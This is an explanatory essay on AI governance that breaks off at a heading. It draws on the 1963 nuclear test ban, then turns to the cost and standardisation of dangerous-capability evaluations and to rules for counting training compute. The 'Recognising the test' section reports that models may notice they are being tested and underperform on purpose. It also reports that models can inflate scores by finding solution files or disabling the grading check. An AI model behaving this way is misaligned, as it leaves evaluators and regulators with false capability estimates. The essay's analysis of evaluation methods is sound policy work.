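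The demand for a ban also helped produce the measuring tools, because it led the US government to fund much of the science. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. A government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, and Congress funded the work at that level.

### Three inspections or seven

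By 1962 the new research had led seismologists to cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The United States reduced its request from about 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy that December, according to the Arms Control Association.

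Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer on the number of test ban inspections. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, traces the misunderstanding to two informal conversations held without an interpreter. Soviet officials thought the Americans would accept two to four inspections, while the American negotiator insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. By February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, Washington was asking for seven and Moscow was offering two or three.

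Suppose that a country has 12 unexplained events in a year, two of which are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would have a 45% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have an 85% chance. Seismologists could help produce such figures, but they couldn't determine whether a 45% risk of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or whether four more visits were worth the extra access to Soviet territory. An article in War on the Rocks that applies the episode to monitoring AI likewise treats both numbers of inspections as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

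People who knew about the same advances in seismology drew different conclusions from them. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock, suggested that the advances had made the American demand look unwarranted. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons, told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the two governments had agreed on a number.

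When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections. The negotiators turned to a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The negotiators initialled the text within ten days, and it contained no provisions on verification. The US military chiefs made an extensive underground testing programme a condition of their support, and the Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

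The scope of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty largely followed the available tools, since governments could already detect most of the banned nuclear tests from outside one another's borders. The exception was tests in space, which the treaty banned even though an American panel had concluded in 1962 that they would be difficult to detect. The governments had failed to settle a difference of four inspections for underground tests, which the treaty didn't ban, but they accepted considerable doubt about space. Perhaps they thought secret tests there were hardly worth the trouble.

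### What better detection changed

Seismologists soon found a much better way to identify explosions. A seismic event sends some waves through the Earth's interior and others along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce interior waves of the same strength, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Among events of magnitude 4.5 and above, researchers could recognise 90% as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions. They could identify the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

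But governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the early talks failed, and negotiators didn't produce the text of a comprehensive ban until 1996. Better detection had weakened the case for frequent inspections without reducing the military's wish to test.

Richards and Zavales argue that the perceived weakness of seismology did a lot to prevent a full test ban in 1963, when both leaders apparently wanted one. If they're right, a reliable method available five years earlier might have changed the outcome, which would support Steinhardt's point about having tools ready before a political opportunity arrives. The Senate's reluctance and Khrushchev's last-minute refusal make this uncertain. Many of the improvements in seismology also came from monitoring the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed.

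### Rules for AI that came before the tools

Legislators have often written AI rules before the tools to implement them were ready. In *Position*, Reuel and three co-authors compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the techniques available in 2024. The requirements covered data, compute, models and outputs, and in each area they found that many of the necessary tools were underdeveloped or didn't exist.

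Compute thresholds are the closest parallel to the fuel economy case. Developers could already roughly count the operations in a training run, so the EU could write a threshold into the AI Act. But Reuel and her co-authors found no way for an outsider to verify that someone was training a large model. A threshold for AI depends largely on what companies report, whereas in 1975 the regulator ran the fuel economy test itself. Experts and officials also have to work out together how to define the count, as Bucknall (2025) describes in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*. Experts can propose which computation to include, but officials have to decide whether to cover a handful of models or many.

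Rules required evaluations before the tests existed. Besides the AI Act's demand for standardised protocols, *Position* examines President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for developers of powerful models to report adversarial test results based on guidance that a federal agency had yet to develop. The paper also cites a review that found no existing evaluations for a wide range of risks.

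Watermarking became popular with policymakers while its reliability was still in doubt. Bucknall, who co-wrote *Position*, recalls that it was "a massive thing in policymaking circles" although nobody was certain that a watermark could survive deliberate attempts to remove it. He also questions what watermarking is supposed to achieve, particularly for text, which anybody can reword. The Biden order was more cautious about watermarking than about testing. It called for work to identify existing methods and develop better ones.

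Some of the other gaps in *Position* aren't purely technical. The AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to have "appropriate statistical properties", with special attention to bias, but people disagree about what counts as fair. Chinese rules require recommendation services to promote mainstream values and "positive energy", but existing training methods can't guarantee that a model will follow any given set of values. Research may make such goals easier to meet, but somebody still has to choose the definition of fairness or the values, just as governments had to choose how many inspections were enough.

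Officials also need to understand what they are measuring. Reuel and her co-authors give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. American regulators wrongly classified some of its flight-control software as low-risk because their engineers hadn't fully understood how it could fail, and the software was later implicated in two crashes.

### Necessary, helpful or irrelevant?

*Position* makes a strong case for research that would make existing rules enforceable. It is also evidence that rules can pass without the tools to enforce them, because legislators in three jurisdictions passed such rules. The 1963 treaty likewise banned tests in space without the tools to monitor them. For underground tests, adequate monitoring was available for a generation before negotiators agreed on a text. A tool is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to pass. Steinhardt's list doesn't show how often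 tools lead to rules, because he chose examples in which they did.

Enforcement can still require a measuring tool. Without an agreed test, Congress could have passed a fuel economy law in 1975, but regulators could not have enforced an average of 27.5 miles per gallon.

Tools seem to help most when a crisis creates demand for a rule and the measurement is already routine. That supports building them early, but EPA developed its test for pollution control, not in the hope of a future fuel economy law. The equipment, staff and years of data were therefore in place when the embargo began. An AI tool that developers or officials already use for another purpose is more likely to be ready than one that nobody uses until a regulation requires it.

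## Can tests for dangerous capabilities be standardised and made cheap?

Developers and government institutes already test new models for dangerous capabilities, before most of the rules that might need those tests exist. The fuel economy test of 1975 was also in use before the rules that needed it. But EPA could run the same driving test on every year's cars, whereas an AI test may be out of date within a year or two, and somebody then has to pay for a new one.

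### From a threat to a verdict

Suppose an official wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network with little human help. The tester begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. An amateur with $500 to spend poses a different threat from a state agency, so the tester has to decide which attacker's budget to match. This step needs hardly any computing, but it takes time from people who know how real attacks work.

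The tester then chooses tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises outside testers to define what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Public benchmarks are free, but models may have learned the answers in training. Private benchmarks take skilled labour to build. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a private set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI made it with CAISSI (until recently called CAISI), a centre for AI standards and testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

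The tester also recruits people to attempt the same tasks, because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. A model that solves 40% of the tasks looks weak if skilled people solve 90%, but alarming if they solve 10%.

Testers then elicit the model's capabilities. The International Network's guide recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping groups. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. Testers who tune on the tasks they report will overstate what the model can do on other tasks, which the guide calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Testers must also decide whether to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Switching them off usually requires the developer's cooperation.

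Only then does the tester run the evaluation, at a cost of

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Grading is cheap when a program can check the answer, for example when the task is to find a hidden password. For a written plan, testers often use another model as a judge, give it a detailed marking scheme, and compare a sample of its marks with human ones. People should still read some of the transcripts, because they can't tell from an average score that a model misunderstood its instructions.

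Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold and decides whether the model is too dangerous to release. The guide does not cover how to interpret results. If a model solves 60% of practice break-ins, officials still have to judge what it could do to a real company with alarms and security staff.

### What the runs cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) presents the EvalEval Coalition's accounting of what many of these runs cost. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or under $2 per attempt and about $4,400 per model.

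These figures cover one attempt at each task, which isn't enough to tell ability from luck. Eight attempts would raise the total to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. On one customer service benchmark, success could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times out of eight. If the agent had an independent 60% chance on every task, it would succeed all eight times on fewer than 2% of them. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and far less so on others, and a single run can't show which.

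Repeated attempts are even more important in tests for misuse than in tests of commercial quality, because an attacker who can try again needs an agent to succeed only once, while customers need it to succeed every time. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but it would probably fail a test that consisted of a single attempt.

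| Test | What one evaluation covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One commercial model answering questions in 42 settings | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA | One agent on general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| HAL | Nine models on nine agent benchmarks | $40,000 |

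In PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 research papers, an agent based on OpenAI's older model o1 used about $400 of model time per paper, or $8,000 in total. Grading by a small model added $66 per paper, and most of the remaining cost was hardware rental. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as running the agent. OpenAI also made a version that grades the code without running it. This cuts the total cost to about $4,200 but no longer tests whether the replication works.

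Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. They used different models and different scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and manage its work. A tester who picks a poor scaffold can pay nine times as much and still underestimate what AI can do.

These sums are trivial for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. Even with eight attempts per task, a HAL-style evaluation of one model would add less than 0.1% to that cost. University groups and journalists would find the sums much harder to afford, and even government institutes can run out of money while they still have technical ideas to try. Cheaper runs would therefore mainly help the people who check a developer's claims, and would do little to reduce the developer's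 own compliance cost.

### Why exams shrink and agent tests don't

Researchers have made older kinds of tests much cheaper to run. HELM is a benchmark that scores models' answers to questions. A later analysis showed that testers could run it with between 1/100 and 1/200 of the computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. In another project, researchers cut a benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate the full score to within about 2%.

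This works because most questions do little to distinguish one model from another. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help to rank them. If a share p of models answer a question correctly, the variance between models is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when half of them succeed and falls to about 0.05 when only 5% do. With thousands of short questions to choose from, researchers can find a hundred informative ones and use them to predict models' results on the rest.

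An agent benchmark may have only a few dozen tasks. Each may take hours, and the same agent may pass a task one day and fail it the next. The best available method keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents passed, which preserves the agents' rankings but cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Testers can't save much by shortening the tasks either, because they want to measure whether an agent can carry out long tasks. When a test requires the agent to train a new AI model, the article finds no general method of compressing it.

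Even these modest savings may be unsuitable for a safety rule. Compression mostly preserves the ranking of models, but an official needs to know whether a particular model is above a threshold. The filter for agent tests also removes the tasks that almost every earlier model failed. In a test of dangerous capabilities, those may be the tasks that matter most, because the official needs to find the first model that can solve them.

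Regulators could still use short tests to decide which models need thorough ones. Suppose 100 models need checking, a short test costs $100 and a thorough one costs $36,000. If the short test clears 90 models, the total cost is $370,000, compared with $3.6 million for testing every model thoroughly. The short test has to be easy enough that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass it, so that failing it is good evidence of safety.

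### People are the expensive part

METR's RE-Bench gives agents seven research engineering problems and up to eight hours for each. One pass through the suite costs $140 to $840 in computing hardware at the article's prices. For the human baseline, experts made 71 attempts. If each attempt had taken the full eight hours, at an assumed $100 an hour, the experts' time would have cost about $57,000, at least 67 times the hardware cost of one pass.

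Testers can reuse a baseline for as long as the tasks remain useful, so its cost per model depends heavily on how long that is. A $57,000 baseline costs $1,900 per model if it is used for 30 models, but $11,400 per model if the tasks become too easy after five.

Laboratory uplift trials are harder to reuse. Researchers randomly assign people to work with an AI model or with only ordinary resources such as an internet search, and compare how many succeed. This can show whether a novice can actually grow a virus with the model's help, while a question-and-answer test can show only that the model gives correct answers about how to do it. For a biological threat, participants may need laboratory space, supervision and weeks of work, and faster software can't shorten the time cells take to grow.

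The number of participants a trial needs depends on how often they succeed. The sample clause in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* defines help as substantial if it raises the chance of success by half. If 10% succeed without AI and 15% with it, a trial needs about 690 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates are 40% and 60%, about 100 in each group are enough. At an assumed $2,000 per person, the larger trial would cost around $2.8 million and the smaller around $400,000. A better model may also come out before either trial ends.

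Testers haven't yet agreed on how to run such trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the trials' methodological problems and suggests solutions. In November 2026, NIST announced a first draft of official guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence) and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Until there is an agreed method, testers will be tempted to use cheaper substitutes, such as DualChem. FedScoop reports that Scale tried DualChem on roughly 30 models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. This is useful evidence about safeguards, but it doesn't show how many novices could turn the answers into a working chemical.

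### Cheaper tests and harder tasks

Steinhardt expects evaluations to become cheaper as people do more of them, and he is probably right about a fixed test, because token prices fall and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. A regulator that wanted to know only whether a model had reached the level of 2024's models could find out more cheaply every year.

But a regulator of frontier models mostly wants to know about abilities that no earlier model had. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked at 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, and compared the time skilled people take to complete each task with the fewest tokens any agent needed. The number of tokens rose roughly in line with human time, though with a lot of variation. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions.

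AISI had earlier estimated that the length of cybersecurity task a frontier model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. If testers keep using tasks at the limit of what models can do, and the tokens needed grow in proportion, then token prices must fall by about 83% a year to keep the cost of one attempt constant. Prices wouldn't have to fall as fast if models became more efficient. The human baseline would also get more expensive, because experts would have to work on longer tasks and their wages don't fall with the price of computing.

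### What common practice can fix

Some of the cost of testing comes from duplication. A developer, a university group and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a percentage score that nobody else can build on. Hugging Face describes a shared format, Every Eval Ever, into which records from several testing programs can be converted. The article claims that using each result from the expensive benchmarks twice would save more money than all the compression techniques combined. That may be true for released models, but an unreleased model has no earlier results to reuse, and full transcripts of a test on biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish.

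Shared software also prevents mistakes. Testers who write their own programs may introduce bugs that look like differences between models. AISI's open framework Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot provide a standard way to send questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. Benchmarks contain faults as well. In the original version of one airline customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

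NIST has written two documents on these problems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices released in January 2026. The draft covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, run a test, and analyse and report the results. NIST took comments until the end of March and doesn't appear to have published a final version. The International Network's guide, which builds on 800-2, still referred readers to the draft in July.

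Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praised the draft's structure but argued that it focused too much on average accuracy. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, attempting each task five times. They found that models released between early 2024 and late 2025 had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and to ask for variations in wording and reports of how severe each failure was. Severity matters to a regulator because an agent's mistake could be a harmless formatting error or a deleted database.

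NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, finished in February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. Generalised accuracy is nearly always what matters for a safety rule, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tester's questions.

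In a simple case, the standard error of generalised accuracy is

√(B/n + W/(n × k))

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of attempts at each, B is the variance in difficulty between questions and W is the variance between attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy, the B/n term disappears because the questions are fixed.

Suppose a rule sets a limit of 75%, and a model scores 70% on 100 questions with one attempt at each. If B is 0.15 and W is 0.06, the 95% confidence interval is about nine percentage points either way, so the model's true score could be above or below the limit. Five attempts at each question reduce the margin only to eight points. With 400 questions and one attempt at each, the margin falls to 4.5 points, and the whole interval lies below 75%. This takes 400 runs instead of 500, but somebody has to write 300 more questions.

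NIST also recommends generalised linear mixed modelling, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together. With data from 22 models on three benchmarks, it gave more precise estimates than the usual averages, though it requires more assumptions. It also showed that the difficulty ratings question writers had assigned on a graduate-level science test were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. Adopting such methods would cost testers almost nothing, but NIST notes in a list of open measurement questions that some published results don't even have error bars.

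International agreement has advanced furthest on the simplest tests. The International Network consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the resulting list of agreed practices and open questions in February. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July meeting in Seoul, where the first full guide followed.

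The guide tells testers to keep complete records, label each version of a test, report uncertainty and try small runs before large ones. It also says they should always grade models in the same way but need not give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one may make another look incapable. This is sensible, but it leaves a company some freedom to choose prompts that make its model look more capable or, in a danger test, less capable.

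The guide mainly covers ready-made tests with automatic grading. It excludes uplift trials, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it mostly refers readers elsewhere for long tasks that require tools. It therefore leaves out many of the tests that a rule on dangerous capabilities would need most.

### How much computing should the model get?

AISI found that a model's score can vary greatly with how much computing testers allow it. In AISI's set of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. No model could complete one simulated attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

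AISI expresses the overall effect as a time horizon, here the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For models at the current frontier, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and truthfully report these two different figures. The estimated trend in frontier progress over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

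A rule could specify a budget, but choosing one is difficult. At $15 per million tokens, the input price that Hugging Face quotes for Claude Opus 4.1, 2.5 million tokens cost $37.50 and 50 million cost $750. For a set of 78 tasks, one attempt at each would cost about $2,900 with the smaller budget and $58,500 with the larger. Eight attempts at the larger budget would cost $468,000. (Real bills would differ, because output tokens cost more.)

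AISI proposes reporting a curve of scores at different computing budgets and looking for the point where more computing stops helping, which it calls the minimum informative budget. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so larger budgets would have been wasted. The institute is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If that works, it would save testers far more on agent evaluations than choosing tasks carefully does.

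The right budget for a safety decision also depends on the attacker. A capability that costs $50,000 to use is out of reach for most amateurs today, but if token prices fall by 90%, it will cost $5,000. A model could therefore pass a well-run test and become dangerous later without its weights changing. Rules that treat test results as permanent would not account for this, so evaluators need to report the budget and date with each result.

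### Recognising the test

Testers can search transcripts for remarks suggesting that a model knows it is being tested, and the International Network advises reporting them. But a model that makes no such remark may still have recognised the test, and measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open problem. If a model does worse on purpose in a test of dangerous capabilities, testers will miss what it can do, and repeating the test more times won't reveal the error.

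Standardisation may make this problem worse. A uniform test has a familiar layout and wording, and discussions of it will end up in the training data of later models. Testers can vary how the tasks look and keep their content secret, but secrecy makes it harder for others to check their work. Access to a model's internal activity may also help, but that falls under methods for outside audits.

Models can also score higher than their abilities justify. They may look up the answers online, find a solution file left on the test computer or disable the check that would mark them wrong. Cutting off internet access prevents them from looking up answers, but it also makes the test less realistic, because an attacker's model would have that access.

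### How long does a test last?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch had dropped or corrected faulty problems in between, so the two scores come from slightly different sets, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

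Mathematics isn't a dangerous capability, and some safety tests may last longer. But many legislative processes take more than 14 months, so a statute that named a particular benchmark could take effect after every frontier model had passed it. The old test would still be somewhat useful for screening smaller models, but officials would learn nothing from it about new frontier models.

One response is to stop using fixed tasks. An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, messy job in a real setting, such as setting up an online business, and people study closely how it went. Such a job is hard to saturate and resembles real use much better than a list of questions. But next year the websites, customers and competitors will be different, so evaluators can't tell whether a second agent did better because it was more capable or because it had an easier market. A single trial also provides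 no error bars. Officials can use these evaluations to learn of an ability they hadn't thought to test for, but the results are a poor basis for a legal limit.

### A fixed protocol with changing tasks

In July 2026 NIST launched a more practical arrangement, the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that grades models on data that isn't available elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It started with a few models and tasks and will add more in four phases, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results. It can change the questions while keeping the same platform and conditions of entry.

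A dangerous-capability standard could work in a similar way. It would specify how testers split the tasks, how they choose a budget, how many attempts they make, what they record and how they calculate uncertainty. A public body would replace the tasks when models began to pass nearly all of them. Legislators would refer to the procedure and leave the task list to that body, much as Winter and Bullock want agencies to be able to update definitions. By contrast, Congress tied the compliance test for fuel economy to the procedures of 1975.

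It is hard to keep the threshold constant when the tasks change. A score of 60% on the new set may represent more or less ability than 60% on the old one. Exam boards deal with this by giving some candidates questions from both papers and adjusting the scale, and evaluators could do the same with models. They would need models for which neither set is too easy or too hard, and rapid progress leaves little time to test such models. The adjustment also assumes that a more capable model does better on nearly all tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set, so any common scale will be approximate.

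Some variation between tests is also desirable. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for organisations to build assessments around their own needs. A hospital buying a diagnostic system has good reason to want a different test than a bank would. Legal limits on frontier models need more uniform tests, because the same ability shouldn't count as safe at one company and dangerous at another. OpenAI, which would have to follow such limits, called for common measurements in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* in September.

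So it seems feasible to standardise the protocol, and for question-and-answer tests much of the work is done. The tasks will remain a continuing expense even with a standard. They need an institution with steady funding and staff who can keep secrets, and the United States may not have one. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* says the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its safety assessments. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence, and NIST did release the centre's draft on uplift in November. The article also puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year. The whole budget would pay for about 30 rounds of HAL with eight attempts per task, or three of the larger uplift trials.

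## How can training compute be counted?

Thorough tests are expensive, so a regulator needs a cheap way to decide which models to test. The EU and California both use the amount of computation that went into training. A developer can calculate this with a few multiplications, using figures it already keeps because computing is expensive.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Training compute roughly tracks capability. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of a text. Training compute also tracks spending, so a threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. And a developer has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will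 use before the model exists.

A company can estimate training compute before it trains a model, which is earlier than any test of the finished model could give a result. The AI Act therefore requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask companies to estimate the total before the main training run and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The notice gives the count to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the company reached it. Officials can then prepare for an evaluation, although Erben and colleagues point out that they can learn little from an early notice about the risks of an untrained model.

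### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, mostly weights. When the program processes a token in training, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. This is the forward pass. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For most large language models, this gives

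training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can theoretically perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. With 10,000 chips, a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100) and 40% utilisation, the developer reaches 9 × 10^24 FLOP in about 26 days.

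The model-based formula needs adjusting for some designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The developer should count only those, so a trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion at a time counts as a 100-billion-parameter model. The formula also omits some of the extra computation that long documents require, but this usually matters little. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

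The hardware method's estimate depends heavily on utilisation, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. If the hypothetical cluster ran at 45% instead of 40%, the same 26 days would give 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer must also use the peak speed for the precision used in training, because a chip works about twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

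The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies report both estimates and take their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the hardware estimate for the hypothetical model were 1.4 times the other estimate, at 1.26 × 10^25, the mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25 and the model would exceed the threshold.

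The European Commission chose a looser rule, which lets a company use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A reported 9 × 10^24 could therefore mean a true figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. This margin hardly matters for a model at 10^26, but it gives a company close to the threshold some freedom to choose whether to report a figure above or below it.

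The methods also differ in how much sensitive information they reveal. A rival would learn a good deal about how the developer builds models from the number of parameters and tokens, while the number of chips and days is usually less sensitive. But a hardware total doesn't show how much compute each job used, so if the law excludes some jobs, the developer has to go back to the details of the model.

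### What belongs in the total?

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data generated by other models. Suppose the developer of the invented model used another model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training data. Generating text needs only forward passes, so this takes about 2 × parameters × tokens, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to the original 9 × 10^24 gives 1.1 × 10^25. The model therefore exceeds the EU's threshold only if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

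The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sets out its preferred counting rules in its *Issue Brief*. The Commission's guidelines contain another set of rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles meant to make the count harder to manipulate.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
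|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | No explicit rule | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible | Counts, unless the data was already free and open |
| Training a larger model to teach a smaller one | No explicit rule | Does not count | Counts, unless the larger model was already free and open |
| Discarded training runs | Do not count | Do not count if they helped only by teaching the developer's staff something | Count |
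| Recomputation to save memory | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Recomputation here means repeating steps within a training run, not the checking method of the same name. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. A developer that is short of memory can delete these results and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them would repeat the whole forward pass, adding 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the invented model's original total and bringing it to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

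The Frontier Model Forum leaves recomputation out of the count because it doesn't make the model more capable. If it were counted, two developers could train identical models and only the one with less memory would exceed the threshold. Casper and colleagues reply that developers can use narrow definitions to hide large parts of a project, so the count should cover all the computation the hardware performed. Their concern is reasonable in general, but it applies poorly to recomputation, because repeating the same arithmetic gives the developer no hidden advantage.

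They have a better case on discarded runs. The Forum excludes these runs because the final model contains nothing directly from them. The European Commission excludes computation that helped only through lessons learnt by people, such as exploratory research. But a developer may train ten versions of a model and release the best, and the other nine helped it choose that one. The Commission already applies this reasoning to synthetic data, where a company that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. Counting all ten versions of the model would be consistent with that rule, but the guidelines don't discuss that case.

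The Commission's rule on synthetic data also has a gap. It exempts publicly accessible data because this may be impossible to distinguish from other material on the internet. The developer in the example could therefore publish its 10 trillion tokens and bring the count back down to 9 × 10^24, though its rivals could then use the data too. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count any data the developer released recently, for example in the six months before work on the model began.

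**Distillation**, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes the biggest difference to the count. For example, a teacher with 400 billion parameters might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and then generate 2 trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student on them takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the student's total under the Commission's rules is about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher's own training counts too, the total is about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 30 times as much.

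According to Casper and colleagues, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek's V3 model leaves out the training of R1, a stronger "teacher" model from which V3 partly learned. They credited a draft of the EU guidelines with counting teachers, but the final version excludes the teacher's training. One argument for excluding it is that a teacher may have dozens of students, and adding its full training compute to each would make even a weak student look like a frontier model. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to measure how much a teacher's training contributes to another model's capabilities. But a threshold that excludes the teacher's training can miss a small model that has learned a dangerous skill from the teacher.

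The rules also shouldn't discourage safety work. The Commission excludes tests that don't improve the model, and Casper and colleagues would exclude anything a developer does solely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption for safety training because the same techniques can make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable, itemised report that justifies every exclusion. This would make the exclusions harder to abuse, but it would also add paperwork and give the regulator more of the developer's secrets.

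### The thresholds in law

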